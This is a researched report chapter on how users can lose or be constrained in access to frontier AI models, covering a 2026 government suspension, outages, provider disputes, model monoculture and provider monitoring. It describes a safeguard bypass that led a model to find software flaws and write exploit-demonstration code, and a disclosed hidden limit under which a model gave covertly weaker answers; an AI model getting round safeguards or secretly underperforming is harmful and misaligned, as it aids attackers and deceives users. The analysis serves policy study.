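### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest case of a government cutting off a frontier model began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 refused fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend software against attack.

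At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that, in legal terms, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing the models to any foreign person. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

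The government had targeted particular accounts, but Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models. If Anthropic had checked users' nationality in advance, it might have kept serving its American customers, but it would have had to collect identity documents from a vast number of people who used the models only for simple tasks such as writing emails.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way round Fable's safeguards that led it to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit them. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the Trump administration feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards in the same way. Bove also cites a Politico report that the administration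 had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

Anthropic objected that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same weaknesses. All eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration code. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. It also argued that no provider can block every bypass, so requiring this would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

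The tests answer part of the government's concern well, because stopping Fable from writing the code protects hardly anyone if eight other models can write it. But Anthropic was testing what the Amazon researchers had already got out of Fable, and officials could not be sure on 12 June what else the method might produce. Most of the public detail about the dispute also comes from Anthropic, which was defending its product. The company reports that researchers at the government's own testing centre have since judged both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That supports its case, but it would be stronger evidence if the centre reported it directly.

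The case also shows how many roles one company can have in the supply chain. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents computers to it, sells its models and competes with it, and a report by Amazon's researchers led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's newest product. There is no evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith, and researchers who find a flaw should report it. Anthropic later worked with Amazon to review the evidence.

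Access was restored in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. By Bove's account, the group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Partners abroad still had no access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those services.

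Fable also came back with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and passes them to Opus 4.8, which made Fable slightly less useful to some programmers than it had been before they lost access.

### What the suspension can and can't show

There is little good evidence of what users did during those nineteen days. The easiest course was to return to Opus 4.8, which stayed online along with Anthropic's other models. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, say businesses using the withdrawn models in their working systems stopped in the middle of tasks. They don't say how many businesses this affected or how long each took to recover.

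In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every program that called the two models and to disable it or send its requests elsewhere. It also warned that a company might have to check its data rules and its promises to customers before switching to another model. The advice doesn't show what companies did, but the firm identified a real risk, which is that some software automatically adopts a provider's latest model. A company with such software could have lost access to Fable in the middle of a job without ever having decided to use it.

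The suspension shows that a government can remove a frontier model from users worldwide within hours. It is a poor guide to how much disruption such a loss can cause, because the models were only three days old. Almost nobody had had time to reorganise their work around them, and users still remembered how they had worked the week before. A ministry that lost a model after two years would have to rewrite its templates and retest its software, and some of its officials might never have done the job without that model.

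Mythos users had more to lose than most, because Anthropic says that no other model finds and exploits software weaknesses as effectively. If attackers had struck a hospital that week, its security team would have had no equal substitute. But these users had been using Mythos 5 for only three days.

Governments had interrupted AI services before. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. The American order affected users everywhere, not just in one country, because the provider was American. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Woodward and Rogoyski report that foreigners who used American software remotely had not generally counted as receiving an export before.

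They doubt that the precedent will be limited to one company. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for the government to review frontier models before release, and other leading developers have reportedly accepted government approval of who may buy their most advanced systems. Anthropic thinks more restrictions are possible, since it warned prospective investors that the US government's actions and attitudes could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

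But the way the dispute ended may make another sudden withdrawal less likely. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most powerful models, so they can raise concerns before customers start using them. Users might instead wait longer for a model, or never get it, and they would have little way of knowing what they had missed.

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could also restrict its companies' future models, including the open-weight ones that some countries regard as insurance against American decisions. Those countries would keep the copies they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind newer models.

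### The outages of 3 September 2026

Technical faults interrupt access far more often than governments do, but usually for much less time. On the morning of Thursday 3 September, California time, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok (SpaceXAI's model) all failed. Individual outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). The times below are in Pacific Time and come mainly from the companies' status pages, as reported in the press.

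| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Provider's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 6:30 | About 10:00 | An outage at SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | About 7:43 | Main fix at about 8:17, more errors later | A routing error |

OpenAI declared the whole incident over at 9:15, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, or at 9:55, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

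Suppose the transport ministry used Claude and kept ChatGPT as its fallback. The fallback would have worked for the first eighty minutes of Claude's outage. At about 3:43 on a Thursday afternoon in London, ChatGPT failed for some users too, and for the next 34 minutes the ministry might have had access to neither. This would have disrupted the work of a team with a paper due on Friday, but the team would probably still have met the deadline.

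Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that no public information confirms a common cause for the three outages. SpaceXAI is the only one of the three companies to have named a failed facility, and it did not explain what went wrong there. It apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, because it rents computing from SpaceXAI, including all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre also in Memphis. Claude and Grok also failed within minutes of each other. Anthropic has not said whether its outage originated in Memphis.

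OpenAI's fault began more than an hour later, and the company blamed a routing error. Some people on X suggested that users who had lost Claude and Grok turned to ChatGPT and overloaded it. That is possible, since a fallback that works for a few thousand users may not cope with millions, but nobody has shown that extra traffic caused the fault. A fault at a large cloud company looks unlikely. ITPro found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud downtime, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, said it was working normally.

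If a problem at the Memphis building did cause Claude's failure, a customer who used Grok as a fallback would have paid two providers and still relied on that one building. Cursor, a program for writing code, lets users choose among models from several providers, but it still had problems that morning. Cursor blamed the faults at Claude and Grok, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*.

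Switching to an older model might not have helped in September either. Anthropic's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 during the June suspension, but International Business Times lists it and the older Opus 4.6 among the models that failed in September. ITPro lists only Claude models newer than these.

Downdetector, a website where people report faults, received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its highest total for the service in over a year. That total shows that the disruption was unusually large, but not how many users it affected, because most people with a problem never report it and some report it twice.

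Most office work can wait three hours, but software that answers a company's customers or sorts a hospital's urgent messages can't. Whether the three outages had a shared cause matters to the organizations that run such systems. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies can't judge how likely this is to happen again while the providers leave the cause unclear.

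### Disputes between companies and their customers

A provider can also decide to stop serving a particular customer. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought Cursor, and Musk's Grok competes with ChatGPT.

Cursor's users would lose OpenAI's models inside the program because of a deal they had no part in. But they had eleven weeks' notice and could switch to another model in Cursor or use OpenAI's models in a different program. Switching models would be harder for a programmer who had spent a year adjusting her instructions to one model, since another may respond to them differently.

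Advance notice can matter more than how long a loss of access lasts. The June suspension lasted nineteen days, but it came without warning, so users had to find a substitute while their work was stopped. The cut-off at Cursor would be permanent, but most users could prepare for it during a normal workday, before losing access.

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the customer rather than the provider moved to end the relationship. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. After talks deadlocked, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March 2026 to classify the company as a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued. President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

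Those six months suggest that the government did not expect to replace Claude within days. But politicians set the deadline during a dispute, so it indicates only roughly how long the work would take. The military might have needed only a day to find another model for drafting letters, but a year to approve one for its classified systems.

The dispute also shows that people who use a model at work can lose access to it because of their employer's decisions. A Pentagon analyst who relied on Claude could lose it even though Claude and the analyst's account still worked. Anthropic's refusal shows that a provider can set limits too, by selling a model but forbidding some of the uses a customer wants it for.

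### Higher prices, tighter limits and retired models

People can lose much of a model's usefulness while it stays online. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for the first week. After 7 July, they had to buy usage credits to keep using it. Subscribers who couldn't afford the credits had effectively lost the model, although Anthropic had announced that access was back.

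Price rises can affect many customers because so many pay by usage. Business Standard reports that usage-based payments brought in about $3.8 billion, or 83%, of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion revenue in 2025. If Anthropic doubled its price, a ministry that spends £500 a month on checking its forecasts would hardly notice, but a company that uses the model to answer a million customer messages a month might have to stop or rebuild its service.

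Providers' costs could push prices up. Anthropic lists a large rise in the price of computing among its risks, according to UDN. Competition pushes prices down, and the price of a given level of ability has so far generally fallen as newer, cheaper models appear. A user who needs only what last year's best model could do is therefore fairly safe from price rises, more so than one who must always have the newest model.

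A provider could also run out of money. Woodward and Rogoyski call frontier AI companies commercially fragile because they have borrowed and invested far ahead of their earnings. According to thezvi, Anthropic's filing shows that it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, which gives some reason to doubt that it is in immediate danger.

Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by thezvi's count. The Wall Street Journal puts its cloud computing agreements at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, an average of roughly $45–64 billion a year. Anthropic can't cancel most of these agreements even if customers leave. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, equivalent to about $67 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, the cloud agreements alone would take between two-thirds and nearly all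 of it. Even with no sales, Anthropic's reserves could cover the average payments on these agreements for two or three years, though its other commitments would shorten that. Customers would probably still notice signs of trouble in advance. Woodward and Rogoyski expect another company to buy a failing provider, in which case its models might survive under new prices and terms.

Providers also retire old models, partly because running them takes up computers that newer ones could use. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. Many users complained, and OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

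GPT-4o had been available for more than a year when it was removed, unlike Fable 5, so its removal is a better example of people losing a familiar model. But many of the complaints were about losing its friendly manner rather than being unable to work without it. People who needed it for work could use GPT-5, which was more capable at most tasks.

Replacing a model with a better one can still cause trouble. A ministry might have tested the old model on 500 past forecasts and learned that it underestimates traffic at weekends. It would have to repeat the tests on the new model, which might make fewer mistakes overall but make them where staff aren't used to checking. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which is probably enough time to rerun 500 forecasts but may not be enough for a hospital that needs a regulator's approval for every change.

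The table below compares these cases. "Substitute" means something users could turn to at the time, whether or not it was as good.

| Case | Who decided | Notice to users | Duration | Users affected | Substitute available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | US government, for foreigners; Anthropic, for everyone else | None | 19 days | All Fable users | Opus 4.8 and rival models |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government, for foreigners; Anthropic, for everyone else | None | About two weeks for some US organisations, longer abroad | A small group of security partners | Less capable models |
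| Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, September 2026 | Nobody; technical faults | None | From about half an hour for ChatGPT's main fault to three and a half hours for Grok | Some users of each service | Other providers, or an open-weight model on one's own hardware |
| OpenAI models in Cursor, announced August 2026 | OpenAI | About 11 weeks | Permanent, if carried out | Cursor users who choose OpenAI models | Other models in Cursor, or another program |
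| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | US government, as the customer | Six months to phase it out | Disputed in court | Military users | Other providers' models, after approval |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | None | Days, for paying users | ChatGPT users who preferred it | GPT-5 |

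## Shared errors and a narrower range of ideas

Suppose the transport ministry never loses access to its models and they give good advice. It can still run a new risk if everyone it consults uses the same one. Take three advisers who work separately, each wrong about a yes-or-no question 10% of the time. If the ministry follows the majority, it goes wrong only when at least two of them do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

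Suppose a ministry decides yes-or-no questions by the majority view of three advisers, each of whom errs independently 10% of the time. The majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If the advisers all pass on the answer of one model that also errs 10% of the time, they always err together, and the majority is wrong in 10% of cases. Even if the model errs only 5% of the time, the ministry does worse than it did with independent advisers, although each adviser's error rate has halved.

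The risk also changes when many users each make one decision. Imagine 1,000 cities that need a forecast of how quickly drivers will switch to electric cars. If each makes an independent forecast with a 10% chance of error, about 100 cities will get it wrong, and the number will usually be between 80 and 120. If they all use one model with a 5% chance of error, the expected number falls to 50, but there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 are wrong. Sharing a model may therefore be worse, because a city that has made a mistake can normally borrow staff or copy a policy from one that hasn't, and it couldn't do so if every city had made the same mistake.

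Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop.

### A better tool that leaves both firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In its main example, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is slightly more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

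Suppose two firms are each hiring one person, and A is the best candidate, B the second best and C the third. The algorithm wrongly ranks them A, C, B, while Firm 1's evaluator puts B first. If Firm 1 trusts its evaluator and Firm 2 uses the algorithm, they hire the best two candidates despite the algorithm's mistake. If both use the algorithm, the first to choose hires A and the second hires C, so neither hires B.

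The evaluator could just as easily have been the one who was wrong, so the example needs averaging over many possible rankings. This can be done with the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse. In it, each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let the factor be 2 for the evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm, so that the evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 59%. If the best candidate is worth £20,000 to a firm, the second £10,000 and the third nothing, a firm can expect to gain:

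| | Competitor uses its own evaluator | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | £12,415 | £12,305 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | £12,721 | £12,330 |

Each firm gains more by using the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. Both therefore adopt it and get £12,330 each, but they would have got £12,415 each if both had kept their evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic planning, where a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

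They prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice is better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm hiring second does better if its competitor is less accurate, because a less accurate competitor leaves better people behind.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm would rather keep its own evaluator. If the algorithm improves until that firm is indifferent between the two, sharing the algorithm gives it only what it would get if it alone went back to its evaluator. By the second condition, it would get more if its competitor went back too. So both firms would be better off without the algorithm, and this remains true if the algorithm improves just enough further that each firm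 prefers it.

The losses in these examples are small. Each firm in the table loses 0.7%, and Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4% in another case. The harm also disappears once the algorithm is clearly better, which with the numbers above means putting the best candidate first more than about 61% of the time. In some ranking models, sharing an algorithm never does harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. The theory also applies only where users compete for the same things, as investors and research funders do, so it doesn't cover two ministries that each plan their own roads.

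Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using a simulated job market where language models ranked real CVs for firms. Among the arrangements that used models, firms hired the fewest of the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. They did best when they used recent models from five companies. Those models tended to agree, but their accuracy made up for some of the lost variety. Applicants got the jobs they liked best when every firm used the same model, because those it ranked highest had several offers to choose from.

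A common objection to monoculture in hiring is that a shared algorithm can shut the same person out of every job. When Kim and colleagues had 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the number of jobs stays the same, so a shared algorithm changes who is left without a job but not how many people are. Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, now thinks monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, but he and Hedden accept that a varied set of equally good algorithms uses more information than one.

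### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81%. To remove this effect, Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

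Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept all the questions and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If they are independent, they choose the same answer on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more than their accuracy explains, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that split their probability between the same options count as similar. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different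 developers, and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes.

Shared errors matter to a team that uses one model to check another's work. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had got 41% right on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

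Both measures assume that unrelated models would spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. But one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, like the ten-cent ball in Shaw and Nave's puzzle. Some questions are also harder than others, so unrelated models may fail on the same ones. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowing for question difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

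However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models have the same blind spot, the calculation treats the question as hard and the blind spot doesn't show up in the results. They demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which then seemed unrelated. The similarity reappeared when they added other companies' models. They say they can't tell which explanation is right for Helm.

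The dispute matters less to someone who wants a second opinion, because a second model is little help if it fails on the same questions as the first, whatever the reason. But the models have not made things worse if people fail on those questions too.

Three newer results suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.
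- *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) had models label documents. In one dataset, two models of the kind behind today's chatbots shared 52% of their errors on average, when about 13% would be expected by chance. They shared less than half as many with RoBERTa, an older model of a different design, so the documents were not equally hard for every system.
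- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not identify which.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the closest recent test on frontier models, had models judge which of two answers was better. The frontier judges were more accurate than open-weight ones but shared more of their remaining errors. Frontier judges from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge. If advisers shared a single answer 42% of the time and otherwise erred independently, their errors would have a correlation of 0.42. The ministry's three advisers would then produce a wrong majority in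 0.42 × 10% + 0.58 × 2.8% = 5.8% of cases, roughly halfway between the 2.8% for fully independent advisers and the 10% for advisers who always give the same answer.

Some of that correlation may come from faults in the test. When a judge is right almost every time, some of its few recorded errors may be on questions whose official answer is wrong, and every good judge will be marked wrong on those. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) audited a test of rough numerical estimates and found that faulty official answers explained little of the shared error. But the audit covered small models, which make many real mistakes, so its finding may not apply to highly accurate judges.

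### Similar answers where none is wrong

A slogan or a research idea can't be wrong in the way a forecast can, but when models give everyone similar suggestions, people try fewer different ideas. If every city asks a model for ways to cut traffic and receives the same four, each may get good advice, but other approaches go untried.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 requests that have many good answers and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then used these to score how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, though this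 is less surprising for models from the same company.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures need a better comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extreme. But two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains but is much smaller than it first appeared.

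Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and nobody has measured how often they would do so if given the same request, so the figure doesn't show that the models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from language models. It may become steadily harder to find out how varied people's ideas were without AI.

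### Writing and research topics

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, and some of them could get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories by writers with access to GPT-4 as more creative, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with, but those stories were also more similar to each other.

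Seeing AI's ideas doesn't always narrow the range of a group's ideas. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze and colleagues asked people to think of new uses for everyday objects after seeing earlier suggestions. When many of those suggestions came from AI, the group's ideas became more varied, although individual ideas were no more creative. One reason this result differs from Doshi and Hauser's may be that people in this experiment were looking for something nobody had suggested, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers were looking for a story to write.

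Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in science. Their Nature paper, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered about a 4.6% narrower range of topics.

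Most of those papers used older, specialised AI methods rather than frontier models, so the result is only indirect evidence about chatbots. The study also can't show that AI caused the narrowing, since scientists may use AI mainly on topics that already have plenty of data. This pattern would still be a concern if funders moved money towards those topics because the papers come faster. A general-purpose model might have the opposite effect by making topics with little data easier to work on, but this study can't test that.

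### What sharing a model has in its favour

People shared mistakes and fashions long before AI. A generation of traffic engineers may learn from one textbook, and Shaw and Nave's unaided participants often made the same mistakes as each other. This is a good reason to distrust any measure of similarity that has no human comparison, including Kim and colleagues' main figures. Where a comparison exists, though, models are usually more alike than people. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), players in a game earned more if they made the same choice as their partner. Pairs of models matched 53% of the time and pairs of people 31%, so the models did better. When the aim was to choose differently, models still matched 9% of the time, more often than people did.

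Users can also ask for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as asking the model to avoid what most models would write. The most effective ones reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be due to chance. A prompt can therefore make the most popular idea less common, but it is less clear that it produces many new ones. Most users will not think to ask for variety. A provider could add the instruction for them, but it would then be deciding how unusual everyone's answers should be. Jiang and colleagues also want developers to train models for variety, but they did not test a method. None of these measures helps with factual errors, for which users need models that make different mistakes.

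The best argument for sharing is that one repair can help everybody. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions. A shared error also has more users who might notice it. If each of 1,000 cities has an independent 1% chance of spotting the error in its forecast, somebody will almost certainly spot a shared error (1 − 0.99^1000 is more than 99.99%). If each city's forecast had a different error, about 990 of the 1,000 errors would go unnoticed.

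This works only if the cities check independently and a city that finds the error tells the provider. If they all ask the same model to check its own forecast, they have in effect checked once, and the chance of finding the error could stay close to 1%. Cities that make their own forecasts can compare them, and a large difference is a sign that at least one is wrong. With a shared model, every city gets the same figure, so the error may become visible only when actual traffic differs from the forecast. The provider can then correct the model for everyone within a day, but the cities will already have built roads based on the wrong forecast.

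## What providers can see, and how they can change the answers

A provider that can correct a forecast for a thousand cities in a day can also read what the cities send and change its models' answers for its own reasons. Suppose the transport ministry drafts its plan for a congestion charge with Claude. Anthropic could learn of the plan before the public does. It could also announce that it will send certain questions to a weaker model, or weaken the answers without telling anyone. The ministry can negotiate what Anthropic stores and switch suppliers if it dislikes an announced restriction, but it can't respond to a change it doesn't know about.

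### What the provider sees and keeps

Encryption protects a request on its way to the data centre, but a model on the provider's computers normally needs readable text, so the provider could copy the request once it arrives. The main safeguard against this is the provider's contracts. Anthropic keeps conversations from its consumer plans for a time, while businesses with sensitive work often negotiate *zero data retention*, under which the provider stores neither their requests nor the answers.

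Anthropic stopped offering that arrangement for its strongest models when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Under its *Covered Models* terms, it kept all requests and answers for at least 30 days, even when customers used the model through another company's cloud. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that this overrode zero-retention agreements they had already signed. A bank with such an agreement could keep its protection only by staying on an older model.

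Anthropic had a reasonable purpose for storing conversations. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A filter that judges each request separately can miss this, but the pattern is plain when the requests are viewed together. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can read conversations that the automatic filters flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes everything after 30 days unless a filter has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

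That last exception can be large. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT answers it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI had to keep saving new chats until late September. The court later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The preservation order did not cover businesses with zero-retention agreements, which suggests that such agreements help protect users, since a provider can't hand over chats it never kept.

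The European Union's data protection rules limit how long a company may keep personal data and what it may use the data for, but a ministry's draft policy or a manufacturer's unfinished design may contain no personal data. The owners then have to rely on confidentiality clauses and trade-secret law, and they would first need to discover that someone had misused the material. The mathematicians who accuse OpenAI of using their work on the Navier–Stokes problem are in roughly this position, though OpenAI denies the accusation. An access log that neither side could alter might help settle such a dispute.

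Anthropic relented in September 2026. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud space the customer controls, and offered eligible customers zero retention until the system is ready. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers can also hold the encryption keys and choose fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, though customers pay for the storage. Under this arrangement Anthropic doesn't hold the archive, which helps customers who worry about theft or court orders, but The Stack points out that it still monitors how they use the model.

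### Restrictions that users can see

Fable 5 came with filters that detect requests about subjects such as cyberattacks and biology. When a filter detects one in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. A program that calls the model directly gets a refusal with a reason, and its developer can choose to have Opus answer instead. Providers' terms generally allow such restrictions, and few laws require a company to answer a question.

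How much users lose depends on what they ask. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data in which more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. But DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks on one test of long office and research projects. On a set of hard science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus answered the questions Fable refused, and 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.

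Users can easily miss a switch between models even when it is announced. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had graded. The ARC Prize Foundation might have checked independently, but it declined to run its verified tests because the 30-day rule would have put its secret questions on Anthropic's computers.

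### The hidden limit in Fable 5

One of Fable 5's restrictions originally took effect without notifying the user. If someone asked for help with building frontier models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many computers, Fable would give a reply that looked ordinary but was less helpful. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, the long safety document that providers publish with a new model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Anthropic said it could alter the request before the model received it, adjust the model's internal workings while it answered, or lightly retrain the model.

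Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) still gives the reason for having some limit. Anthropic feared that its model would speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the people it worried about most were the least likely to obey them.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a later statement that gives the reason for hiding the limit. If users are notified when a filter is applied, they can probe it by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. A visible filter therefore has to be broader than a hidden one, and it catches more innocent requests. Anthropic estimated that its hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

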